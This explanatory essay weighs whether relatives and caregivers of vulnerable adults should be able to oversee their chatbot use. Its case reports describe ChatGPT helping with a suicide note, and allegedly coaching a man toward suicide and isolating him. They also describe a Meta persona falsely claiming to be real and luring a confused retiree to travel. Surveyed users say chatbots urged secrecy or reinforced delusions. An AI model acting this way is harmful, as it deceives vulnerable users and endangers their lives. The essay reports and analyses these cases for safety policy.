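# Family members and caregivers as overseers of vulnerable adults' chatbot use

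## Which adults are meant, and what could someone else see or change?

Many adults talk to AI chatbots about their health and worries, and some of these adults are suicidal, delusional, intellectually disabled or living with dementia. Their relatives, paid caregivers and clinicians usually don't see any of these conversations.

An essay published by STAT News (2026) describes Doug, a retired minister and writer with dementia, who was bored, and his wife Gabriella, who was struggling to fill his days. Doug began talking with "Jane", a chatbot that would discuss his accomplishments for as long as he liked. According to the essay, this made both of them happier, at least for a few hours.

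Suppose a daughter learns that her father, who has early dementia, spends several hours a day with a chatbot while she is at work. She doesn't know what they talk about. It could be his old sermons, but it could also be his tablets, his savings, or a growing belief that the neighbours are robbing him. She could ask him, arrange to be alerted if something alarming comes up, take charge of the settings, read the conversations, or delete the app. Each option has a different downside for him, and he may be fully able to refuse them all.

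Her father is a vulnerable adult, meaning a person over 18 whose illness, disability or circumstances raise their risk of harm. The label alone does not mean he cannot make his own decisions. His daughter would become an overseer if she could see or influence his chatbot use, as would a guardian, paid caregiver or clinician.

### Decision-making capacity

Whether the father can refuse depends on his decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a decision. Capacity is specific to a decision and a time, so no one can say whether he has it in general. He may be able to decide whether his daughter reads his chats but not to judge an investment that came up in one of them, and on a bad evening he may be unable to do either.

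Many legal systems presume that an adult has capacity, and whoever disagrees has to show otherwise. In England and Wales, this is the first principle of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which adds that an unwise decision is not proof of incapacity. California's Probate Code has contained a similar presumption since the 1990s, and states that a person with a mental or physical disorder may still be capable of making medical decisions or signing contracts. For the daughter, this means that a diagnosis and an odd habit are not enough to show incapacity. Adults are allowed to spend six hours a day with a chatbot, even if it may be a poor way to spend a retirement.

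Three arrangements are common when an adult needs help with decisions. A guardian, called a deputy in England and Wales, is someone a court has authorised to make some or all decisions for an adult. A power of attorney is a document in which an adult who still has capacity authorises someone to act for them. Some versions stay in force after the adult loses capacity. In supported decision-making, the adult makes the decision, and chosen supporters help them understand, weigh and communicate it.

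Guardianship is the most restrictive arrangement. AARP's *Assistance with Decision-Making* says that older and disabled adults are often placed under guardianship automatically when something less restrictive would have been enough, and calls for those alternatives to be considered first. This is the policy of an American membership and advocacy organisation for older people, not a statement of the law. It matters for chatbots because a family that seeks guardianship to control an app may take away far more than access to the app.

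### Four groups of adults

People in suicidal crisis often still have the capacity to make their own decisions. Suicidal thoughts alone do not show that someone lacks this capacity, though severe depression or intoxication can remove it temporarily. The main reasons to involve another person are therefore the danger and the short time available to act, since a crisis can peak and pass within hours.

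Oversight also has to account for the many people in this group who deliberately hide their distress. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The most common reason for turning to AI, given by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Only 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, so a good number had a possible overseer they trusted and were protecting that person. One in five feared what might happen if they told a professional. One of them, who was also a caregiver, worried that a hospital admission would leave nobody to watch a husband with Alzheimer's disease.

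The same survey gives some reason to involve another person. Two-thirds of respondents with active suicidal thoughts said that a chatbot had normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an ungrounded belief, compared with 44.1% of those without such thoughts. Yet the people at greatest risk had the weakest preference for escalation. Respondents ranked six possible replies to a message about wanting to kill oneself, and the researchers scored how strongly each person preferred crisis resources or a handoff to a human over more conversation. The score was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with any, and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk. A score near zero means indifference rather than refusal of help, but a safeguard seems unreliable if it depends on the person wanting it in the moment.

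Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, typically through delusions (fixed false beliefs) or hallucinations. Mania is a period of abnormally high energy, little sleep and unrealistically ambitious plans. In both, decision-making capacity can change quickly, and someone who is unable to weigh a decision about their chats during an episode may be fully able to a month later. This is an argument for oversight that ends when the episode does, and for asking people while they are well what they would want during an episode.

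The particular difficulty with this group is that they may lack insight, the awareness that one is ill. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collects 185 reports, 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand. Many involve AI-associated delusions, meaning delusional beliefs that arise or grow during sustained chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused them. Loss of insight appears in 60.0% of the second-hand reports and 22.1% of the first-hand ones. Part of that gap is to be expected, because people who have lost insight rarely report losing it. The gap still suggests that relatives may be the only ones who think anything is wrong. They may also have time to act, since symptoms lasted a median of four months in the reports that gave a duration.

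In dementia, by contrast, capacity declines over years, though with good and bad days. A person in the early stage can often still choose an overseer and limit what that overseer may see. Later they cannot, and somebody else will choose. The daughter's father is probably still at the stage where his own answer should settle the matter, so she has a reason to ask him soon.

A caregiver also has interests of her own. In The Star's *Could dementia patients benefit from an AI companion?* (2025), experts say that companions such as NewDays's Sunny may ease loneliness, keep the brain active and lighten the load on caregivers, but they warn of risks for such a vulnerable population. A caregiver has a motive to keep the chatbot running if it gives her time to rest, or to remove it if she is frightened.

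Intellectual disability is a lifelong limitation in reasoning and everyday skills that begins in childhood. Capacity in this group varies by decision but is often stable over time, with no temporary episodes and usually no decline. A woman with an intellectual disability may know whom she likes talking to and why, but need help understanding that a subscription renews every month or that a company stores what she types. Blanket oversight is a poor fit because it would cover the many decisions she can make as well as the few she cannot, possibly for the rest of her life.

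A person can belong to more than one group. Bor Luen Tang, a biochemist in Singapore, writes in a letter to a medical ethics journal (*Do AI chatbots used for Alzheimer’s disease patients risk worsening psychosis?*, 2026) that suicidal thoughts and acts are often most frequent in early Alzheimer's disease. Tang also argues that chatbot use could induce delusions at the same stage, though this is a worry rather than a finding. If Tang is right about suicidal thoughts and acts, the daughter should not assume that memory is her father's only problem.

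### Seven degrees of involvement

An overseer's powers could range from none to taking the chatbot away. The seven degrees below run roughly from least to most power.

| Degree | What the other person learns | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot urges the user to talk to someone | Nothing, unless the user gets in touch | The user, by ignoring the suggestion |
| Content-free alert: a notice that something worrying came up, without the words of the conversation | That there is a concern, and perhaps its general kind | The user, where the user set it up; the recipient, by withdrawing |
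| Summary of topics or hours | How long the adult talks and about what, in outline | Whoever controls the account or the reporting tool |
| Control of settings | How the chatbot is set up, but no conversation | Whoever holds the password or other key |
| Approval before an action, such as a payment | The proposed action | The overseer can block the action; the adult can drop the request but cannot go ahead alone |
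| Transcript access: the ability to read the conversations themselves | Everything the adult wrote and every reply | Whoever controls the login; the adult, by changing the password or moving to another account |
| Removal of the chatbot | Nothing new | Whoever controls the device or account; the adult, only by finding another way in |

The order is rough because seeing and changing are separate. A daughter who locks the chatbot's settings restricts her father without reading his conversations. If she reads every transcript and never mentions it, she takes most of his privacy without changing anything about the chatbot. Some people would mind the locked settings more and others the reading, and someone who consents to one hasn't necessarily consented to the other.

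At the lowest degree of oversight, who the chatbot suggests contacting may matter a good deal. Varadarajan and colleagues found no detectable link between a chatbot suggesting professional or crisis support and the user contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). Suggesting a friend, relative or peer was associated with the user contacting a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00, interval 1.34 to 3.49). This was a one-off survey that relied on memory, and a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a friend to someone who has already mentioned one. Still, the finding is a hint that the gentlest option can bring in family without any surveillance.

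OpenAI has put much of its effort into this degree. According to its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), ChatGPT now picks up warning signs that build over one or several conversations, with the help of short "safety summaries" of earlier exchanges. These summaries shape ChatGPT's replies and are not summaries for relatives. The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so it would not cover a father slowly talking himself into a delusion about his neighbours unless he began to speak of hurting them or himself.

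The main example of alerts that share no chat content is the feature described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). It covers only self-harm, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that it alerts nobody unless the user has named a contact in advance.

At higher levels of oversight, control can pass to the family. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026), which looks at AI systems for older adults with cognitive impairment, describes some that required family approval before the user could change important settings. When one user tried to make a change, the system required a scan of a second person's face. That user could still talk to the system but no longer had the final say over how it worked. Whether this is protection or an indignity depends on whether the user could have made the decision alone, which a face scan cannot test.

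Someone may read a user's chats even when the user has no overseer. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said it might refer a case to the police if its human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. So at that time, someone at the company could know that a user was suicidal while the user's family did not.

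### How many people this concerns

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which OpenAI treats as a sign of emotional reliance.

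*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) applies the first two shares to the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported at the time and gets about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. By the same arithmetic, the third share also comes to 1.2 million. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new percentages. If the old shares still held, at least 1.35 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning and at least 630,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania. Nobody outside the company can check whether they held. In September 2026, NPR was still using the October 2025 data when it reported that more than a million users a week discuss suicide and self-harm.

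These numbers are uncertain. OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method can move the estimates a lot, and that later measurements may not be comparable. It also accepts some false positives in order to catch more real cases. It compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where a test that wrongly flags one healthy person in a thousand would produce about ten false alarms for every true case. The detection can also miss people, especially those who never say anything explicit. The three categories overlap, so adding them up would count some users twice.

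These shares are not diagnoses either. *An Echo Chamber of One* notes that the 0.07% could reflect psychosis or AI-associated delusions, and the figure cannot separate the two. Nor does the figure show whether ChatGPT made anybody worse. The shares aren't broken down by age, so they include teenagers, and they leave out every other company's products, including companion chatbots, which people use for a continuing personal or emotional relationship.

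For the daughter, the larger gap is that OpenAI's estimates have no category for dementia or intellectual disability, which leaves two of the four groups uncounted. The estimates also don't show how many of the million or so people with signs of suicidal planning had told anyone besides the chatbot.

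## What has happened when only the chatbot knew?

Nobody has counted the adults who told a chatbot something dangerous and told no one else. The evidence is a handful of cases. Most involve a death, because relatives tend to find the conversations when they go through a dead person's phone or laptop. In two of the cases below, the family gave the conversations to journalists. Another is known largely from a lawsuit, and one from a short press account of what relatives found.

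### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg was 29 and had no history of mental illness. She had left her job as a public health policy analyst in Washington and spent a summer travelling. In the autumn of 2024 she moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York, anxious and sleeping badly. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself, helped her find a therapist. Both parents put her in touch with doctors about her physical symptoms. She died by suicide in early February 2025.

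NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a woman's parents learned of her conversations with ChatGPT only months later, when her best friend asked to see her laptop. The log ran to nearly 1,800 pages. Much of it was about things like recipes and job applications, but she had also used a prompt that circulates on Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry. Her mother, Laura Reiley, had noticed her on her phone in the mornings but hadn't realized that she was spending hours in a chat.

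Sophie did eventually tell her parents that she was suicidal, according to Reiley's New York Times essay, *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025). Around early November, she wrote to ChatGPT that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving but didn't want to because of what it would do to her family. ChatGPT urged her to reach out to someone at once. She also wrote that she had told nobody about her suicidal thoughts and was not being truthful with her therapist. When she told her parents in December, she presented it as something passing and said they didn't have to worry.

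For about two months, then, her parents knew that she had had suicidal thoughts but not that she had made a plan or was misleading her therapist. A content-free alert in November would have reached them about a month before she spoke up. In January, they would have learned from the same alert only that self-harm had come up, which they already knew, though it might have made her reassurances harder to believe. The facts that would have helped most were in the conversations, which such an alert leaves out.

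Sophie's suicide risk would probably have been fairly easy to detect, because a request for a suicide note is much harder to misread than a series of gloomy messages. According to NPR, she asked ChatGPT three times to write her note, and it refused twice before writing one. Reiley's essay instead describes ChatGPT as helping her improve a note.

Getting a user's consent to contact family looks harder, because someone who begins by asking a chatbot for secrecy is unlikely to give it a relative's phone number. According to WKBW, a television station in Buffalo, New York, Sophie instructed ChatGPT in her prompt to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals. ChatGPT suggested professional help and the 988 crisis line anyway. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside told Psychiatric Times (2025) that suicidal people share prompts like this online.

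Reiley told NPR that without ChatGPT, more of her daughter's distress would have spilled over into relationships with real people, and that "she might be alive today". The log isn't enough to confirm this because it records what Sophie wrote to ChatGPT, not what she would otherwise have told her friend or therapist. Reiley is more cautious in her essay, where she writes that Harry didn't kill Sophie and that nobody can know whether hospital treatment would have saved her. She and her husband chose not to sue.

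### Austin Gordon

Austin Gordon's story rests more on allegations, because much of it comes from a lawsuit. Gordon, who was 40 and lived in Colorado, died by suicide in the autumn of 2025. In January 2026 his mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson called the death a "very tragic situation" and said the company was reviewing the filings. On 30 January, the Superior Court of California (2026) heard a petition to coordinate ChatGPT cases, including Gray's.

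Gordon's last long conversation with ChatGPT is the best-documented part. Futurism's *ChatGPT Killed a Man After OpenAI Brought Back “Inherently Dangerous” GPT-4o* (2026) draws on all 289 pages of it. In the conversation, which began on 8 October, Gordon asked what the end of consciousness might be like. Over the next three weeks, ChatGPT described death in soothing terms and helped him turn a favourite childhood book into a farewell. It mentioned a suicide hotline once. Gordon sent his last message on 28 October.

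Gray also alleges that ChatGPT isolated her son from people who loved him and coached him into suicide, even though he had told it that he did not want to die.

Some people around him knew he was struggling. According to the lawsuit, he regularly saw a therapist and a psychiatrist. Courthouse News' *Mother says ChatGPT used son’s favorite book to encourage his suicide* adds that he was taking medication and dealing with the end of a long relationship. Gray says she never imagined the danger would come from something she thought of as a tool.

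404 Media's *Tell Everyone* reports that in 2025 Gordon told ChatGPT he was still in love with his former partner, Megan Jones. ChatGPT agreed that getting back together was a bad idea for now and invited him to keep returning to the chat. Jones might once have been his obvious choice for a trusted contact. After the breakup he might have removed her, or left her listed, so that an alert would have gone to someone he was no longer speaking to.

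On 28 August, two months before he died, Gordon asked ChatGPT about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide. Gordon said that Raine's chats echoed the way ChatGPT talked to Gordon himself. ChatGPT replied that its relationship with him was different. A friend who heard the same worry might have taken it more seriously. An automatic alert probably wouldn't have passed it on, since Gordon was asking about somebody else's death.

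The October conversation is a better test. Much of it was oblique, and Gordon said it had started as a joke. Still, the one mention of a hotline suggests that ChatGPT detected some risk, and an alert could have gone out at the same moment. According to the lawsuit, he bought a gun only on the day of his last message, so an earlier alert would have given a relative some time to act before he had one.

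Gray wants the court to make OpenAI notify the emergency contacts of users who express suicidal thoughts. She also wants ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when suicide or self-harm comes up. The second safeguard could undermine the first, because users who learn that mentioning these subjects ends the chat have a reason to be less open about them, which would leave OpenAI with less to report.

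Gordon left notes asking his friends and family to read his ChatGPT history, and this conversation in particular. But he wanted them to see it once they could no longer stop him, which is very different from agreeing to an alert.

### Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue's family spent a whole day trying to keep him at home. He was a 76-year-old retired chef in Piscataway, New Jersey, who had never regained his mental focus after a stroke in 2017. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost walking in his neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

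Horwitz's Reuters report, *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (2025), reconstructs what happened next from the family's account and the chat transcript. On the morning of 25 March, Wongbandue began packing to visit a friend in New York City. He hadn't lived there for decades, and Linda suspected somebody was luring him there to rob him. She questioned him, put their daughter Julie on the phone, sent him on an errand and finally hid his phone. By early evening their son had called the police. According to the family, the officers said they could not stop him leaving and could at most persuade him to carry a tracking tag. The police did not respond to Horwitz's questions. Wongbandue left at 8.45 pm, fell near a car park while hurrying to the train, and died three days later.

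The friend was "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta created and offered on Facebook Messenger. In their entire conversation, which was about a thousand words long, Wongbandue mentioned his stroke and his confusion and repeatedly asked whether Billie was real. The chatbot replied that it was and gave him an address and a door code. The persona's name had "AI" in small type under it, but it also had a blue tick beside it, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic.

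His family read the messages the day after his fall. Until then, they knew that he was confused, where he was going and when he was leaving, but not that there was nobody to meet. They could have learned this in a few minutes by reading the messages on the phone Linda had hidden.

A self-harm alert would not have helped here, because nothing in the conversation concerned self-harm. If his family had been notified that he had arranged to visit a chatbot, they would have had a much better argument than that he no longer knew anyone in the city. He might not have believed them, because the chatbot kept insisting it was real. Even so, this is the case where one piece of information seems most likely to have changed what happened.

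Meta could also have prevented it without involving the family. Its internal standards, which Reuters saw, placed no restrictions on chatbots telling users they were real people or proposing to meet. Julie thinks the chatbot's claim to be real convinced her father that someone was waiting for him. Four months after his death, a Reuters reporter found the persona still suggesting in-person dates. Meta declined to comment on the death. It seems odd to ask relatives to watch for an invitation that the company could have stopped its chatbot from making.

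### When relatives can see a delusion

Relatives of people with AI-associated delusions often notice a great deal but don't know what to do about it. Harrison Dupré, in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, describes a mother who booked a flight to see her son, a formerly successful professional in his early thirties. She and other relatives were shocked to find that he had become addicted to methamphetamine and to an all-consuming relationship with ChatGPT. This is the family's account, and methamphetamine can cause psychosis on its own, so it is hard to tell from this case how much the chatbot contributed.

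An earlier warning might have brought his mother sooner, but she would still have had no power over a grown man who didn't want help. A system that looks only for self-harm would not have warned her at all. Taking the chatbot away might not have worked either. The article quotes a description of people "so deep in it that they don't need ChatGPT anymore" because they see their delusion in everything. If that is right, relatives have the best chance of helping early on, when the signs are easiest to dismiss as enthusiasm.

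There are also cases where the person who most needs a warning is someone the user would be unlikely to name as a trusted contact, such as a woman he is stalking. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports on a woman who is suing OpenAI in California and alleges that the company knew her stalker was dangerous.

### Why people keep it from those who would help

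Sophie Rottenberg lived with attentive parents and had a therapist. Gordon, according to the lawsuit, had a therapist and a psychiatrist. Most of the 202 American adults whom Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed also had help. In that survey, 71.3% were seeing a therapist or taking psychiatric medication, and only 15.3% had gone the whole year without professional help.

The respondents' reasons for turning to AI were mostly about other people. Most did not want to burden or worry anyone (62.4%), and 53.0% expected to be judged or misunderstood. Fewer said professional help was unaffordable (30.7%) or not available soon enough (29.2%). Some didn't think their problem was serious enough for a professional (27.7%) or feared the consequences of telling one (21.3%).

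When respondents picked their single most important reason, 49.0% chose an interpersonal one and 18.8% chose cost or availability. This somewhat overstates the difference, because the questionnaire offered four interpersonal reasons and only two about access, an average of about 12% and 9% per option. The burden answer was still the most common choice on both questions.

It also fits what Sophie wrote. She gave the effect on her family as her reason for not wanting to die, and when she finally told her parents, she told them not to worry. Reiley told NPR that her daughter was ashamed of falling apart after years of success. For someone in that position, an alert to a parent would do what she was using the chatbot to avoid. Some people would be relieved to have the decision made for them, and others would avoid writing anything that could trigger an alert next time.

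People hid suicidal thoughts before there were chatbots. Varadarajan and colleagues cite a 2020 study of why patients conceal such thoughts in psychotherapy, and they connect this kind of concealment with fears of involuntary hospital treatment and police encounters. Chatbots may add to this concealment. Of the 21 respondents who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital in the past year, 90.5% reported at least one of three harmful chatbot behaviours, one of which was discouraging them from talking to other people or suggesting that they keep a secret. Promises of confidentiality also correlated modestly (0.28) with heavier reliance on AI.

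The survey cannot show whether chatbots replace human support or fill a gap where there was none. For 16.3% of respondents, AI was the only support they used, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. That is about 23 people. They may have withdrawn from others because the chatbot was easier, or they may have had nobody left. The respondents were also paid volunteers from an online panel.

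### Would they have wanted someone told?

Respondents ranked six replies to a suicidal message. Connecting the user immediately to a human was ranked first by 21.8% of them and last by 24.8%, both higher than the about 16.7% expected from random ranking. The most popular reply was to acknowledge what the person had said and then show standard crisis resources.

The preference for resources or a handoff, scored from −3 to +3, fell from +1.30 to +0.54 to +0.07 as risk rose. The score combines three replies, two of which only display crisis resources, so the fall does not show how people at high risk feel about human contact specifically. They may be tired of being shown hotline numbers.

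The question also didn't mention relatives. It concerned an imaginary user and an unspecified human, who could have been a trained counsellor, a police officer or a sister. Many people who use AI to avoid worrying their families would presumably rather talk to a stranger, but someone who fears being sent to hospital might prefer the sister. The survey therefore doesn't show whether suicidal adults would accept an alert to their family, and the 24.8% can't be read as opposition to one.

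Respondents did agree that they wanted a chatbot to be open about the limits of privacy. They rated this second among seven qualities, just behind honesty about uncertainty and well ahead of emotional warmth, which came last. People who care that much about who can see their words may well object to an alert they only learn about afterwards.

### How often would a warned relative prevent a death?

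Three of the four cases above are known largely because they ended in death. A woman who told ChatGPT about a plan in November, told her sister in December and recovered by spring would not make the news. A man whose brother got a warning and made matters worse by shouting at him probably wouldn't either. When only the deaths are known, it's easy to find the sentence in each conversation that should have triggered a warning and assume that the warning would have helped.

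The survey does include some of the survivors. Of the 107 respondents who considered it very or extremely important to stay safe from suicidal or self-harm urges, 65 said AI helped them do so often or almost every time. This is their impression, not a measured effect, but it should make anyone cautious about safeguards that drive people away from the chatbot. The chatbot did not reliably help the other 42 stay safe.

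There is reason to think relatives could help. Whiteside told NPR that a suicidal person is less likely to act while with other people. Varadarajan and colleagues point to experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help them, which suggests that the fear of being a burden is often exaggerated. However, those experiments did not involve suicidal crises or unsafe families. According to an established theory of suicide, believing that others would be better off without you contributes to the wish to die. A relative could weaken that belief by responding warmly, or confirm it by panicking or complaining.

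Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs a human trained in assessing suicide risk. Most relatives have no such training, but they can stay in the house, lock away a gun or phone the therapist, and these actions may matter more than saying the right thing. In Sophie's case, the phone call might have helped most, because her therapist did not know she was suicidal.

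Nobody has measured how often relatives warned by a chatbot company have prevented a suicide, or how often the warnings have done harm. The closest evidence is from the survey, where users had twice the odds of contacting a trusted person when a chatbot had suggested a friend, relative or peer. Suggesting one of these people was also more strongly associated with contacting a professional than suggesting a professional was. But both results measure contact, not survival, and in both the user chose to make contact, which is different from a relative getting an unexpected text.

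OpenAI could start to find out whether its Trusted Contact feature helps. The feature appeared in May 2026, after all three deaths, and the company told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no figures. OpenAI could show the invitation to a random half of users and follow both halves, including those who ignored it. This would be less misleading than comparing users who named a contact with users who didn't, because people who name one are probably more willing to accept help. Suicide is rare enough that even a very large trial might not detect a difference in deaths, so the trial would also have to count outcomes such as emergency visits and ask users whether they were glad that someone had been told.

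## Do the reasons for parental controls apply to adults?

Parents can already oversee their teenagers' chatbot use with tools that the chatbot companies built for them. A daughter whose father has early dementia might reasonably ask why she can't have the same tools. Most of them are less than two years old, and they give parents less than she might expect, because OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI won't show parents the conversations.

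### What parents can see and set

OpenAI made parental controls available to all ChatGPT users on 29 September 2025 (*Introducing parental controls*). Either the parent or the teenager can invite the other to link accounts, and the link takes effect only if the other accepts. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes the controls as of the start of December 2026. A parent can block ChatGPT during chosen quiet hours, turn off features such as voice, image generation and memory, and keep the teenager's conversations out of OpenAI's training data. By default, no quiet hours are set and training is on. A parent who links the accounts but changes no settings mainly gets a stricter content filter and safety alerts. The teenager can't undo individual settings but can end the link at any time, and OpenAI then tells the parent.

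OpenAI's alerts to parents at first covered only self-harm. They now also cover signs of disordered eating, and since July 2026 OpenAI has alerted parents when it permanently closes a teenager's account over violence. Trained reviewers check concerns about self-harm and eating before an alert is sent. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, says in Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* that the company aims to reach parents within an hour of the prompt. The alerts don't include the content of the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff won't give parents the transcript if they ask for it.

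Unlike OpenAI, Meta gives parents a list of the topics their teenager has asked its AI about, which it introduced in April 2026 in *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*. According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, parents see up to ten topics from the past seven days, and the teenager sees the same list. Each topic appears with all its possible subtopics, whichever one the teenager asked about, so a question about a sprained ankle could appear under a heading that also covers substance use and recovery. If the daughter had such a list for her father, his fear of the neighbours might appear as "Relationships", along with anything he had asked about his grandchildren.

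In July 2026 Meta added alerts to parents about suicide and self-harm (Meta, *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations*). A person reviews every chat that the detection system flags, and Meta alerts the parent even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. In October it extended topic lists to the separate Meta AI app (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*) and self-harm alerts to Facebook (Bell, 2026, *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*). Parents can also limit teenagers' time on Meta's apps to as little as 15 minutes a day (Meta, 2025, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*). Meta no longer lets anyone under 18 talk to its AI characters, but that rule would not have covered Thongbue Wongbandue, who was 76.

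In March 2025, Character.AI, a companion chatbot service popular with teenagers, began sending parents a weekly email listing how long their teenager spent on the service and which characters they talked to most (Axios, *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"*, 2025). The teenager had to switch the email on, so it was very easy to avoid, as Futurism pointed out. The company later ended open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Parents linked to a teenager's account can see screen time but can't limit it, according to the help pages of k-ID, the company that handles the linking.

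In 2025, Google opened its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 whose accounts are supervised through its Family Link service, and let their parents turn the chatbot off.

Someone other than a parent may still end up with the transcripts. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and is trying to sell its users' accounts and chat logs, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. A judge approved an opening bid for an auction planned for 1 December, and 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale because of children's privacy. By their count, the data cover more than 21 million American accounts, of which 2.1 million belong to minors. The rest presumably belong to adults, who may object to the sale just as much.

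### Do the controls work?

Nobody seems to have measured whether these tools make teenagers safer. It isn't even clear how many families use them. Meta says the number of American teenagers under supervision more than doubled in a year, but it gives no base figure, so the share could have risen from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%.

Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes an October 2026 test of whether the alerts reach parents, run by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group. Its researchers set up ChatGPT accounts for four fictional 13-year-olds, in the US, Canada, the UK and Ireland, and linked each to a parent account. On each child's account, they asked 30 questions about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. The British and Irish parent accounts got an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm.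 The American and Canadian ones got no alerts, though the researchers kept checking for at least five days. None of the four parent accounts got an alert about eating disorders.

Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, had received an eating-disorder alert a month earlier. They reported that alerts came only on older accounts with weeks of sensitive history. That doesn't fit the British and Irish results, since those accounts had almost no history. Four accounts are far too few to estimate a failure rate, and nobody outside OpenAI can see why two parents got no alert. Still, a parent who gets no alert can't conclude that nothing happened, and neither could an adult's relative.

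Older parental-control apps offer some evidence about side effects. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which excessive surveillance damaged trust and held back teenagers' independence. It also cites a study in which 76% of children's reviews of such apps gave one star. The children who write reviews are probably the angriest ones, so this figure is a poor guide to the average family.

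Yu and colleagues also interviewed eight American parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology. The participants read excerpts from real Character.AI conversations donated by users aged 13 to 21. Parents tended to see high risk as soon as one alarming topic, such as suicide, came up. The experts looked for patterns over time, such as repeated references to self-harm or growing dependence. Parents wanted notifications about a wide range of subjects, including sex, drugs and bullying, with summaries of the risky conversations. The experts preferred to involve other people only in a crisis and otherwise to rely on safeguards aimed at the teenager.

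One reason to side with the experts is that people may disclose less to a chatbot under broad oversight. *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that children may withhold sensitive information when nobody can assure them of confidentiality. Teenagers may not withhold information from chatbots in the same way, though, and the interviews show only what people want.

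An adult's relatives would probably react much as the parents did, because it is hard to ignore even one frightening sentence written by someone you love. That may be the right reaction when the risk is suicide. The experts' method is better suited to a delusion that grows over weeks, because each message may look harmless by itself.

### From teenagers to adults

Parents get tools that let them step in because a teenager may be in danger and may not see it or may hide it. The argument for giving relatives of vulnerable adults similar tools is that some adults are in the same position, so someone should be able to step in for them too.

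The argument that parental controls protect against danger applies well to adults. Sophie Rottenberg was 29, and a suicide plan is as lethal for an adult as for a teenager. Meta seems to agree, since it is building a way to contact emergency services when anyone, adult or teenager, appears to be at imminent risk of suicide. But danger is only one of the reasons for parental controls.

Parents also have legal authority over their children by default, without having to show that their child makes bad decisions. A daughter has such authority over her father only if he grants it, for instance through a power of attorney, or a court does. This affects both who may receive an alert and what they can do about it. A parent can take a 14-year-old to a doctor, whereas the mother who flew to see her delusional adult son had no power to make him accept help.

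Yet ChatGPT's parental controls don't depend entirely on parental authority, because the teenager has to accept the link and can leave it. Presumably the link usually stays in place because of the parent's position at home, including who pays for the phone. The software itself works by consent, so it could work the same way for an adult. OpenAI has done some of this with Trusted Contact, which it describes as an extension of the teenage alerts. It extended the self-harm alerts, but not the alerts about eating or the control over settings. Some adults might want more. For example, a man with bipolar disorder who knows that his manic episodes start with sleepless nights might well want his sister to control his quiet hours.

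Another reason for parental controls is judgment, which the law presumes children are still developing and adults already have. Both presumptions are crude, since some 16-year-olds have better judgment than some 40-year-olds. But everyone goes through childhood, so the presumption about children treats everyone alike. A similar presumption about people with dementia or schizophrenia would single them out by diagnosis, so controls that an adult hasn't agreed to would need evidence about that particular adult.

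Parents have full legal authority over a 13-year-old, whose judgment the law presumes to be immature, yet the companies still won't show them what the child wrote. So parental controls would be an odd argument for letting a daughter read her father's conversations. She could reply that teenagers need privacy to grow up, while a man with advanced dementia does not, and that he may be in more danger. That's a fair point, but her argument then depends on his condition rather than on the comparison with teenagers.

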